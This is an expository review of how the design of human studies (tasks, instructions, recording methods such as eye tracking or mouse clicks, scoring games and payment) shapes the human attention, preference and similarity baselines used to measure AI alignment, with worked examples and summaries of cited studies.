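# How the Design of Human Studies Shapes the Baselines Used to Judge AI Alignment

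## What a human baseline is and how a study produces one

A human baseline is data from people that serves as the standard for scoring an AI model. The data might be maps of where people look in a photograph, records of which of two answers they prefer, or judgments about which objects are alike. Researchers run the model on the same material and report how closely its results match. They usually call this match "alignment", so the word can refer to quite different things, such as attending to the same parts of an image as people do, writing answers that people like, or sorting objects as people do.

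*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that a surprising number of tests are presented as measuring human-like performance but use no human data. The paper also compares the "correct" answers in common benchmarks with people's responses and finds high levels of disagreement. Collecting human data is the obvious remedy, but people's answers depend on how researchers ask for them. A study's elicitation design consists of its task, instructions, interface, response format, time limit, payment and feedback. Changing any of these can change people's answers, and therefore the model's score.

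### The kinds of baseline and what each can support

An attention map is an image-sized grid of weights marking the regions a person or a model supposedly used. For people, the weights come from eye tracking or from clicks on the parts they consider important. For a model, they come from its internal attention weights or from how strongly each pixel influences its output. A close match between the two maps supports the claim that the model relies on the same visual evidence as people. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) compared maps from 84 image-recognition networks with maps of people's clicks and concluded that networks were becoming less aligned with human visual strategies as they became more accurate.

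A preference label records which of two or more model outputs a person chose or rated higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these labels, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that they had aligned their model to the preferences of one set of labelers, which is narrower than the usual claim that the resulting model does what people want. They also wrote that the instructions, the paid setting and the identity of whoever was asking had all influenced the labelers' preferences.

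Similarity judgments support claims about how a model organizes concepts. In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and pick the one that doesn't belong. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such choices to train vision models whose internal groupings follow human categories more closely, from dog breeds up to the divide between animals and plants. In a human-likeness judgment, a person says directly whether an output or a conversation partner seems human, as in the Turing test. These judgments support the claim that people cannot tell the model from a person under that test's rules.

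Doing well on one of these baselines does not mean a model will do well on the others. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on answers that people had written to others' questions and readers had voted on. One condition weighted every answer equally, and others gave popular answers more weight. The more strongly the training favored popular answers, the lower the probability the models gave to human answers they had not seen. Favoring unpopular answers had the same effect. This follows mathematically, because any uneven weighting moves the training target away from the actual distribution of people's answers. So a model can improve on preference labels while getting worse at imitating how people write. Similarity judgments have a comparable limit. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), two systems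 can represent the world alike and still produce different outputs, or represent it differently and produce similar ones.

### From construct to score

Every study starts from a construct, the thing the researchers want to measure, such as the image features people use to recognize an object. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they choose a task to stand in for it, often from several candidates. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have studied what people consider similar by having them arrange many items at once, rate pairs on a scale, or pick the odd one out of three. The chosen task may draw on something other than the construct. For example, a person who rates pairs has to decide what a "4" means, which has little to do with the objects.

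Participants then receive instructions, which they can interpret differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflect real preferences, gives the example of "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The three are then answering different questions, though their labels look like votes on the same one. Instructions can also differ between the people and the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving both the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools, because otherwise the score reflects differences in working conditions as well as ability.

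Pay and time limits affect how much thought goes into an answer. In one experiment by Fel and colleagues, online workers earned $3.00 for 10 to 15 minutes of deciding whether images showed an animal. They had 550 milliseconds per image, including the time to press a key, because the researchers wanted to capture the rapid first pass of human vision. With ten seconds per image, the same task would have measured a slower process. Researchers who set a time limit arbitrarily can change which process they measure without meaning to.

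The response format limits what people can report. For example, someone who must choose between two answers cannot say that both are bad, as they could if they rated each one separately. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts and found no standard format. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, agreement scales in 22% and numeric ratings in 21%. Even with eye tracking, researchers have to decide how widely to blur each gaze point and whether long fixations count for more.

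Researchers then combine people's answers into a single standard. In the sample of Mei and colleagues, papers that reported the number of annotators typically had three. Only around 30% of papers described any way of resolving disagreements, most often a majority vote. A majority vote gives a 2–1 split and a unanimous 3–0 the same label, so the model's developers don't learn which questions divided people. About half the papers included the guidelines annotators saw, and 29% mentioned payment, which makes it hard to reconstruct how the answers were elicited. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about baselines of human performance.

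The comparison with the model can mislead even when the human data are sound. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small image-captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 students on 200 photographs. The models that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 81–89% of the human benchmark, while those that used a Transformer, the type behind current language models, scored 47–74%. But the LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over the whole picture, about 195 of 196 patches, while people concentrated theirs on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The score was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the regions, so tiny differences in a nearly flat map counted as much as the sharp peaks in human gaze.

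### What goes into an answer

Psychologists have a compact way of writing down the ingredients of a response. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, presents the full statistical version; stripped to its core it is

response = construct + method effect + random error

The method effect is whatever the way of asking adds to the answer. Random error covers lapses of attention, stray clicks and moods.

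Suppose the correct score for how much people rely on a dog's head to recognize the animal in a photograph is 40 out of 100, but the instructions raise everyone's answer by 15 points. Individual answers then scatter around 55, with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 4 people's answers will typically miss 55 by about 10 points, the average of 100 by 2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2. Random errors tend to cancel, so the average's typical distance from 55 shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The extra 15 points are in everyone's answer, so they remain in the average however many people take part. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction between random error, which has no particular direction, and systematic error, which does.

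A study's method can harm an alignment score when it raises some regions of the image and not others. If the instructions raised all regions by 15 points, their order would stay the same, and so would any rank correlation.

Maul also points out that researchers who use only one method cannot split the 55 into 40 and 15, because method and construct vary together in the data and no statistical model can separate them. They need a second way of asking, or some outside evidence, to show that there is a method effect at all. RLHF is vulnerable to this problem because its standard procedure, as Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining people's responses recovers the true signal. These assumptions amount to setting the method effect to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is reasonable for many comparisons,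 especially where one answer is clearly better.

Some of the error that remains after the method effect is also systematic. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the annotator and momentary noise. They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. Adding annotators averages out individual habits and momentary noise, but it does not remove the error caused by ambiguous items.

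### Reliability, validity, ceilings and nulls

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result, whether with the same people or others. In classical test theory, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. *CogGym* (2026), a project that gives the same psychology experiments to people and models, checks reliability by repeating the experiments with new participants and dropping any experiment whose results are unreliable.

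Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. A study can be reliable without being valid. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same labels next month, but those labels will still measure informativeness. High agreement among annotators is therefore good evidence against random error, but it does little to rule out method effects, which can also make people agree.

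People disagree with one another, so even a perfect model could not match all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach given that disagreement. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* computes an upper and a lower bound for it. The upper bound is the score of the single answer that best fits everyone's data, which no model can beat. The lower bound comes from fitting the answer to everyone except one person and scoring it on the person left out.

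Many studies use the agreement between people as a stand-in for the ceiling, but the two can differ widely. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the benchmark was the average correlation between two participants' gaze maps, which was 0.272 when participants had to say what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The best model reached 0.243, or 89% of the benchmark. But a single participant's map is noisy. If people's maps differed only by independent random error, an error-free map would correlate with each of them at the square root of 0.272, about 0.52, and the same model would reach 47% of that ceiling. Noise in individual responses can also make models appear to beat the people they imitate. On one set of odd-one-out questions, the models of Muttenthaler and colleagues scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, while people's agreement with one another was 61.9%. The models' target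 was the majority answer, which varies less than any one person's.

A null baseline, at the other end of the scale, is the score that chance or a trivial rule would get. Fel and colleagues averaged all their human maps, which produced a map weighted toward the middle of the picture, and scored that average against the map for each image as if it were a model. Only 42 of the 84 networks were better than the average at predicting where people would click, even though the average ignores what is in each picture.

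### One model, two scores

An invented example shows how much a human baseline can depend on the task participants are given. A model ranks five regions of a photograph of a dog on a beach from most to least important. One group of people has to name the main object, and another has to remember the scene for a later test. The last column ranks the regions by a trivial rule, their closeness to the center of the picture.

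| Region | Model | People naming the object | People remembering the scene | Center rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog's body | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Red ball | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lighthouse | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Sand | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation takes the difference between two ranks for each region, squares it and adds up the squares. For five regions, the score is 1 − (6 × sum)/120. The model's ranking differs from that of the people naming the object by one place on the lighthouse and one on the sand, so the sum is 2 and the score is 0.9. Compared with the people remembering the scene, the sum is 18 and the score is 0.1. The model is the same in both comparisons, but someone who ran only the naming study would report that it attends to images much as people do, and someone who ran only the memory study would report that it hardly does.

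The center rule, which is the null baseline, scores 0.8 against the naming group, so a rule that uses no information about dogs achieves most of the model's score of 0.9. The rule scores 0.2 against the memory group, which is higher than the model's score.

Real differences between tasks can be milder. Of the 49 students in the study by Christian and colleagues, 27 looked at the 200 photographs to say what a person in the picture was paying attention to, and 22 looked at them to describe the scene. The average maps of the two groups correlated at 0.658. Judging by how well individual students agreed with one another, chance differences alone should have left the correlation near 0.9. The four models ranked in the same order on both tasks, which is some reassurance about the ranking. However, the researchers had trained the models further for the attention task, so the comparison does not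 isolate the effect of changing the human task.

A gap like the one between 0.9 and 0.1 may be a measurement error. In that case, people do rely on certain regions, at least one of the tasks measured this badly, and a better study would get closer to the truth. Or naming and remembering may be different activities, each with its own valid map, in which case both scores are right and the mistake is to report either one as alignment with "human attention". Maul shows that ordinary tests allow both readings. An oral exam may measure knowledge with some irrelevant speaking skill mixed in, or it may measure the ability to explain what one knows. If an employee's family calls her assertive and her supervisor does not, both may be right because she behaves differently at work. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity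 judgments depend on context, which favors the view that different tasks measure different things.

If the gap is an error, results from different methods should converge as researchers improve the instructions, incentives and response format. If the tasks measure different things, the results should still differ however careful the studies are, and each should predict behavior in its own setting better than the other does.

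## How the viewing task and recording method change human attention maps

Attention maps are a good test of whether different methods produce the same result, because researchers have tried several methods on the same photographs. Some researchers track people's eyes, some record what people uncover with a mouse, and others ask people to outline the parts that matter. They call all of the results human attention maps.

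### From gaze, clicks and outlines to a map

People see sharply only in a small area at the center of their vision, so their eyes jump from place to place, with pauses called fixations. Researchers turn these fixations into a map by putting a soft-edged spot on each one, usually about as wide as the area of sharp vision, and adding up the spots from all viewers.

Studies differ in how much each fixation counts. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, left out fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds and gave longer ones more weight. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, ignored duration. This choice affects how much each group of viewers contributes to the map. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, Sirotkina (2026) found that museum visitors over 75 held each fixation 23%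 longer than visitors aged 19 to 34 and made 17% fewer of them. A map that only counts fixations would give the older visitors less weight, while a map weighted by duration would weight the two groups about equally.

Good eye trackers are expensive and usually require a laboratory, so many researchers record mouse movements or clicks instead. In SALICON (2015), online workers see a blurred photograph for five seconds and move the cursor to sharpen the area around it. The cursor's path stands in for their gaze. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (Borji, 2018) reports that this method produced data for 20,000 images, compared with 300 in MIT300, a standard eye-tracking test set. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) used clicks. Each click on a blurred image reveals a small sharp circle, and the researchers map the clicks as they would fixations. ClickMe and VQA-HAT,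 two other collections of human attention maps, also rely on people marking or uncovering parts of an image by hand.

In a drawing task, people see the whole image and outline the part they consider relevant. The map shows how many people included each point in their outlines.

A gaze map can leave out information people used, because they can recognize a kitchen or a beach at a glance, before they move their eyes. Their eyes also drift toward the center of the picture, faces and objects that stand out, whether or not these help with the task. People also look in places where something might be but isn't, so a gaze map includes failed guesses along with useful evidence.

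Outlines avoid most of these problems, but they depend on people knowing what they used. When asked what makes a photograph a desert, one person outlines all the sand and another outlines a small patch of it. Clicking is also deliberate, and it is slower than looking. On one set of photographs, Kim and colleagues recorded 1.3 clicks per second, while eye-tracked viewers had made 3.1 fixations per second. The blur also affects where people click. In one graphic design, a drawing of an eye was recognizable through the blur, so people had little reason to click on it. In another, a note blended into the background and people overlooked it.

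### The same people, three tasks

Müller and colleagues compared gaze and drawing by giving the same people three tasks on the same 60 photographs. They analyzed data from 25 participants, excluding three whose eye-tracking files were lost to a hardware problem. Participants pressed a key to sort each picture into one of six categories. Two categories depended on a single object (lighthouse, windmill), two were indoor scenes (office, dining room) and two were landscapes (desert, wheat field).

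In the first block of trials, participants only sorted the pictures while the eye tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze. In the second, they sorted the pictures again but used a method called gaze-pointing, deliberately looking at the parts that mattered most for their decision. In the third, they sorted each picture and then drew an outline around the relevant area.

The researchers compared these maps with those of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network with a 2016 design, which they had trained on about 1.8 million photographs of scenes. They made the network's maps with Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image raised the network's score for a category. The network's last image-processing layer produces 2,048 grids of 14 by 14 cells, each grid responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly a change in each grid would change the score for a category such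 as "lighthouse". It then weights each grid by that number, discards negative values, combines the grids into one and stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

The network processes the whole image, so a dark area on this map is one that did little to raise the score, whereas a dark area on a gaze map is one where nobody looked.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways. For the Dice score, they kept only the 5% of each map with the highest values and calculated

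Dice = 2 × (area in both maps) / (area in the first map + area in the second map)

Because both areas cover 5% of the image, the score is the share of one area that lies inside the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and two areas placed at random would score about 0.05 on average. The other measure was the Pearson correlation, which uses the full maps. It is 1 if the two maps' values rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

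| Human task, compared with Grad-CAM | Dice: objects | Dice: indoor | Dice: landscapes | Correlation: objects | Correlation: indoor | Correlation: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The effect of the task on the Dice score depended on the kind of picture. For objects, drawings matched the network clearly better than either kind of gaze. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze matched it worst. For landscapes, scores were low for every task, and the differences between tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Drawings had the highest correlation with the network for all three kinds of picture, and the kind of picture made no significant difference.

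Two researchers studying the same people, pictures and network would therefore report different results if they used different methods. One who collected drawings and used the Dice score would report that people and the network agree fairly well about lighthouses and hardly at all about deserts. Another who collected gaze and used the correlation would report modest agreement on both.

The measures disagree most clearly on the landscape drawings, where the Dice score was close to chance but the correlation was 0.55. Participants together outlined 60% of the average landscape, and the network also gave some weight to every part of the image. The correlation is probably high because participants and the network agreed about broad regions, such as sand and sky. The Dice score depends on whether they also agreed about which patch of sand matters most, and in a desert no patch may matter more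 than the others.

Müller and colleagues considered whether drawings correlated better with the network than gaze did simply because they covered more of the image. They rejected this as a full explanation because drawings and gaze correlated better with each other in the scenes where their sizes differed most. The results for objects support their conclusion. Drawings correlated better with the network than spontaneous gaze did, at 0.55 against 0.31, even though the areas they covered, 14% and 11% of the image, did not differ significantly. Smoothness may also help explain the drawings' higher correlations. Gaze maps have sharp peaks, while an outline is flat inside and a Grad-CAM map enlarged from 14 by 14 cells is smooth. In the study of captioning models by Christian and colleagues, blurring the models' maps was enough to raise every model's match with human gaze, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage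 points of the human benchmark.

The choice of method had a large effect compared with the difference between people and the network. On average, participants' drawings correlated more strongly with the network's maps (0.54) than with the same participants' spontaneous gaze (0.39). On the Dice score, however, the drawings were closer to gaze (0.37) than to the network's maps (0.30).

The order of the blocks makes these results harder to interpret. Everyone did spontaneous gaze first, gaze-pointing second and drawing third, with the same 60 pictures each time. The researchers chose this order so that earlier viewings would not affect spontaneous gaze. But people had then already seen and sorted every picture once before gaze-pointing and twice before drawing, and earlier studies found that people make fewer, longer fixations on familiar scenes. The two gaze tasks gave similar maps, with an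 average Dice score of 0.55. This may be because the instruction to look deliberately changes little, or because people returned to places they remembered.

Müller and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first fixation on each picture, and the overlap between the two gaze tasks was 0.58. This is evidence against an effect that builds up during a viewing, but even the first fixations in the second block came from people who had already seen the picture. They think the order had little effect on drawing because people could take as long as they liked to plan an outline, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. A new study could settle whether order mattered by varying it or giving each task to a different group.

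### What changes when a mouse replaces the eye

Kim and colleagues tested on 51 photographs whether clicks match gaze more closely when they come from more people. They measured how well the clicks predicted where eye-tracked viewers had looked, as a percentage of how well those viewers predicted one another. Clicks from 12 people reached 78%, and clicks from 54 people reached 80%. They estimated that clicks from an unlimited number of people would reach only 82%, so most of the gap comes from the method rather than from having too few people.

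On charts and infographics, clicks from 10 people reached about 90%. The type of image may not be the only reason, because the task also differed. People clicking on charts had to write a description and had unlimited time, while people clicking on photographs just looked around for ten seconds. An experiment with web pages suggests that time matters. With the smallest reveal circle, the score rose from 65% to 78% when people had 30 seconds instead of 10, and it was 79% when they wrote a description with no time limit. So some of the gap between clicks and gaze comes from the slow interface, and a study can reduce it by giving people more time.

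Continuous mouse movement is also a problem because the cursor has to cross uninteresting parts of the picture to reach interesting ones. Kim and colleagues found that SALICON needed more than 30 participants to predict fixations as well as BubbleView did with 12.

Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Revisited*, asked whether mouse data are good enough to build and judge saliency models, which predict where people look. They used 700 photographs with eye-tracking data from 15 people and mouse data from at least 86 online workers. The mouse users agreed less with one another than the eye-tracked viewers did. Eye-tracked viewers spent more of their attention on faces than on moving objects, while mouse users did the opposite. Eye-tracked viewers also paid more attention than mouse users to text, and less to things a person could taste, smell or touch.

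Ninety mouse users did not reproduce the eye-tracking maps as well as the 15 eye-tracked viewers did. That comparison favors the eye-tracked viewers, because their own fixations made up the standard. But the mouse results stopped improving much after 40 or 50 people, which again suggests that the recording method affects the maps.

The mouse data worked almost as well as gaze data for training. The researchers trained one model on gaze and an identical one on the online mouse data, then tested both on gaze from a different set of photographs. The gaze-trained model scored 0.715 and the mouse-trained model 0.717 on a measure that corrects for people's tendency to look at the center. The gaze-trained model did better on a measure of how much the maps overlap, scoring 0.390 against 0.364.

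The mouse data were less reliable for ranking models. The researchers ranked eight saliency models by gaze on their 700 photographs, by mouse data on the same photographs, and by gaze on MIT300. The two gaze rankings correlated at 0.95 despite using different photographs, while the gaze and mouse rankings from the same 700 photographs correlated at only 0.73. With eight models, a few changes of position have a large effect on the correlation, and two models that each moved three places account for nearly all of the disagreement. But one of them went from first place to a tie for fourth, which matters to anyone using the ranking to choose a model.

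The contrast likely arises because training mostly requires the broad pattern of what people notice, which gaze and mouse data share. Good models all capture that pattern, so their ranking depends on details such as faces and text, where the two kinds of data differ. Borji wrote in 2018 that many models learned first from SALICON's mouse data and then from a smaller set of real fixations, which uses the mouse data where they are strongest. But one of the field's two main leaderboards also scored models against mouse data, while the other used fixations.

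### The pull of the center

People look toward the middle of a picture whatever it shows, so a model can score well without using the picture's content. Sirotkina tested six saliency models on webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults looking at 83 news images. The score was the probability that a model gave a higher rating to a place where someone had looked than to a place chosen at random, so 0.5 is chance. A plain blob in the center scored 0.715, higher than the best model's 0.692.

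Sirotkina then drew the comparison points from where people had looked in other images, which cancels any advantage from favoring the center. The blob fell to 0.502, below all six models. The correction also reordered the models, and the one that had originally scored highest became the lowest of the four modern networks. Webcams are imprecise, but the blob's lead on the original score held among the tenth of viewers with the most precise recordings. In a laboratory data set, the best model beat the blob by 0.905 to 0.828, although that model had trained on the same data.

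How hard a center-weighted null baseline is to beat also depends on the viewing task. Christian and colleagues built one for each photograph by averaging all their students' gaze on the others. In the description task, it reached 94% of the human benchmark, more than any of the four models they had trained. In the social task, where students said what a person was paying attention to, it reached only 74%. A map that simply marked the people in the photograph reached 80% in the description task and 98% in the social task.

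When the researchers removed the part of each score that the central map could explain, their best model on the description task fell from 89% to 54% of the benchmark. The second-best model fell from 83% to 63% and moved into first place.

Kim and colleagues averaged attention maps across many images and found a peak near the center for fixations but not for clicks. They suggest that people look at the center partly because it is an efficient place to plan where to look next, and that they do this less when they consciously choose each click. A study's procedure may add to this center bias. In the search data that Zhang used, every trial began with a dot in the center of the screen, so Zhang discarded the first fixation.

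### Changing what people are trying to do

Zhang compared how people and AI models respond to the same change of goal. The human data came from two public collections covering the same photographs of everyday scenes. In one, ten people searched each photograph for an object such as a bottle or a stop sign. In the other, ten different people looked at the photographs to prepare for a memory test, although the data set is named for free viewing. Zhang gave matching instructions to two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, and asked them to list the points they would look at. Neither model had special training on human gaze.

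The table gives the average correlation between Qwen's maps and the human maps on 2,474 photographs that contained the target and 2,413 that did not.

| Qwen's goal | Target present: people searching | Target present: people memorizing | Target absent: people searching | Target absent: people memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Memorize | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

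Qwen's search maps were much closer to the maps of people who were searching than to those of people who were memorizing. Its memory maps and Gemma's showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who compared Qwen's search maps with those of people who were memorizing would report a correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.73.

The 0.73 correlation is partly due to an easy task. When the target was present, people found it after two or three fixations, so a model only had to locate the target, such as a stop sign, to match them. Photographs without the target are a better test because the model has to predict where people would expect an object such as a bottle to be. On those photographs the correlation fell to 0.45, still more than twice the 0.19 for people who were memorizing.

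The two human groups differed in their members and viewing time as well as their goal. People who were searching could stop as soon as they had an answer, while those memorizing saw each photograph for five seconds. Extra time lets people look at more of the picture, which would lower the match with a map focused on one object even if the goal had no effect.

Still, time and chance differences between people cannot easily explain another of Zhang's results. For each photograph, Zhang subtracted the memory map from the search map to show which areas gained or lost attention when the goal changed. Qwen's difference maps correlated with the human ones at an average of 0.53 when the target was present and 0.31 when it was absent. Even with the target absent, the correlation was positive for 92% of photographs. Only the instruction had changed for Qwen, so the goal must account for a good part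 of the change in where people looked.

The goal viewers are given can also change how models compare. Zhang cites earlier results on the same collections for DeepGaze II, a saliency model trained on human fixations. DeepGaze II had a correlation of 0.46 with people who were memorizing, slightly better than Gemma's 0.43. With people searching for a target that was present, Gemma was far ahead, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.24 for DeepGaze II.

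A model can match human maps well on each task and still fail to respond to the change in task. The LSTM captioning models of Christian and colleagues had the best scores but adjusted less to the question than people did. Their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.658 for the students' average maps.

### Distortion or a different question

Attention maps differ between searching and memorizing, and between describing a scene and following someone's attention, mostly because these tasks have viewers answer different questions. A more precise eye tracker would not remove these differences, since someone looking for a bottle can reasonably ignore a striking pie on the table. Researchers should therefore compare a model with people who did the same task, and name that task in any claim about the model's alignment.

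Free viewing has this problem too. Kim and colleagues note that some vision researchers think people told to look freely set their own goals. They reply that averaging across many viewers cancels out these goals, but this works only if the goals differ enough. In Zhang's data, the viewers all had the same goal because they expected a memory test.

The cursor's path between two interesting places, the effects of blur and a shortage of time to click all distort mouse data. These distortions come from the equipment and are unrelated to what people find important. Better design reduces them, as the gains from clicks and longer viewing times show. Researchers who need to rank models should treat mouse data as an approximation and confirm the ranking on real fixations.

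People look at the center of an image even when nothing useful is there. Whether this center bias is a distortion depends on what the attention map is used for. A researcher who claims that a model uses the same visual evidence as people should correct for it, but an advertiser who wants to know where people will look should keep it.

Gaze and drawing are harder to classify because either can be the better guide to what people use. In a photograph of a lighthouse, people also look at boats but outline only the tower. In a photograph of a desert, people differ more in what they outline than in where they look. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend drawing when the relevant area is obvious and eye tracking when it is not. They add that choosing a method because its maps match the network's more closely would be circular in a study meant to test that match. Neither method captures what people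 take in at a glance, so a low score against either kind of map is weak evidence that a network uses different information from people.

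## How games and payment shape the attention maps people produce

Marking the important parts of a photograph is slow and dull, and researchers need hundreds of thousands of these attention maps to train a neural network. Some researchers have turned the task into a game, and others have paid online workers per task. Both methods attract enough people, but they also give people a reason to mark some parts of an image and skip others.

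### The rules of ClickMe

In *Learning What and Where to Attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe ClickMe, an online game they ran from February to September 2017. A player sees a photograph with the name of the object above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognizing that object. After the first click, the cursor leaves a continuous trail of squares 14 pixels wide until the round ends, so players can't mark only scattered points.

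The player's partner is VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014. VGG16 receives only the painted parts, as patches 21 pixels wide, which have more than twice the area of the player's squares. The researchers enlarged the patches so that VGG16 could recognize objects within a few seconds, because they wanted a fast and entertaining game. A round ends when the correct category is among the network's five best guesses, or after 7 seconds. The player's score is the share of the time that remains:

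points = (7 − seconds taken) / 7

If VGG16 recognizes the object after 2.1 seconds, the player earns 70% of the maximum score. At 5.6 seconds the player earns 20%, and if time runs out the player earns nothing. Players earned no points in about half of all rounds. The researchers also held 25 contests in which the top scorers won gift cards.

The game drew 1,235 players, who played an average of 380 images each. They produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph. The researchers kept every map, including those from rounds in which VGG16 failed.

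### What the scoring rewards

Players are told to paint what is informative, but they earn points by getting a network to recognize the object quickly. The two goals often coincide, since a dog's face is both informative and quick to paint. They conflict when the information is spread out. Suppose someone can recognize a giraffe equally well from its head or from the long outline of its neck and legs. Painting the head takes a second or so, while tracing the outline takes most of the round. A player who wants points will start with the head, and if VGG16 then recognizes the giraffe, the round ends before the player can paint the outline. So an unpainted area may be uninformative, or the player may not have reached it.

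The ClickMe maps fit this account. Players nearly always concentrated on the faces of animals, even of snakes, whose faces are not prominent. With inanimate objects they favored the front, and parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels. But the maps would look the same if people really do recognize things by their faces and fronts, and people's eyes are drawn to faces even when there are no points to win. Linsley and colleagues did not report a version of the game with the same instructions but no timer or points, which could separate the two explanations.

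Some evidence about speed comes from Clicktionary, the two-player game that ClickMe grew out of. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) had one player, the teacher, paint parts of a photograph. The other player, the student, started with a blank screen and typed guesses as the painted parts appeared. A team's score was the number of squares the teacher painted before the student guessed correctly, and lower scores were better. Skipping an image counted as 100 squares. Participants earned about $8 an hour and could compare their score with the average of the ten best teams throughout the game.

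The researchers split the pairs at the median number of squares they needed. The pairs who used fewer squares produced maps that had sharper peaks and agreed more closely with one another, at 0.94 compared with 0.89 in one experiment and 0.92 compared with 0.84 in another. Every pair played under the same scoring rule, so this comparison doesn't test the rule's effect. Part of the difference may also arise because a teacher who has to keep painting covers more of the picture. But if a reward for speed makes more people play as the efficient pairs did, their maps should become more concentrated and more alike. Reliability would then rise even if the small area that everyone painted were only part of what people use.

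Scoreboards and prizes can also affect how hard people try, but not reliably. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) describes paid proofreading tasks in which a leaderboard improved the work only at the start, because latecomers saw that the leaders were already far ahead. In another task, a leaderboard helped only when workers knew that the top ten would receive a bonus. The leaderboard in the online physics game Quantum Moves broke just after the game launched in 2016, which created an accidental test. *Leaderboard Effects on Player Performance in a Citizen Science Game* (2017) compares more than 4,500 new players who had either no leaderboard, a list of the top five or a personal ranking, and questions whether leaderboards improve performance in general.

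Extra effort has a drawback in ClickMe because the points depend on where people paint. The more a player cares about winning, the more they are drawn to features that earn points quickly. A game can avoid some of this by leaving the task unchanged. Bible et al. (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, had people sort images into five classes on a plain page, while a separate display showed the group's progress and a leaderboard. The display also showed the group's pace, which may have encouraged people to hurry, but no class was quicker to choose than another.

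### What the checks on ClickMe rule out

Linsley and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that ClickMe players learned what VGG16 responds to and painted to suit it. The average player saw 380 images, while the game had 1,000 categories, so players had little chance to learn what the network responds to in each category. They also didn't know how their painting was presented to the network. The 200 most frequent players got VGG16 to recognize the object in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second half. The same players' success rate rose from 49.3% in their first ten rounds to 52.2% in the next ten, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

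These results make it unlikely that players gradually tailored their maps to VGG16. They are weaker evidence against a general strategy of painting small, distinctive parts first, because a player who knows about the timer can use that strategy from the first round. The researchers also measured how often VGG16 succeeded, but points depended on how soon it did, so players could have become faster without raising its success rate.

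The researchers also compared ClickMe with Clicktionary on ten photographs that appeared in both games. The maps correlated at 0.59, about the same as the 0.55 between two Clicktionary experiments on those photographs. Replacing the human partner with a network therefore seems to have had little effect on the maps, although ten photographs is a small sample. But both games reward quick recognition and stop players from skipping around the image. If those rules distort the maps, they would distort both sets in the same way, and the correlation would still be high.

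For a third check, the researchers asked 120 online workers to decide whether partly hidden photographs showed an animal. The researchers chose the visible part using ClickMe maps for half of the workers and, for the other half, mouse maps from SALICON, whose viewers had looked around freely. Workers had 550 milliseconds to see the image and respond. With ClickMe maps, they reached their best accuracy when 40% of the important area was visible, which was 6% of the whole image. With SALICON maps, they needed to see the full image to reach it.

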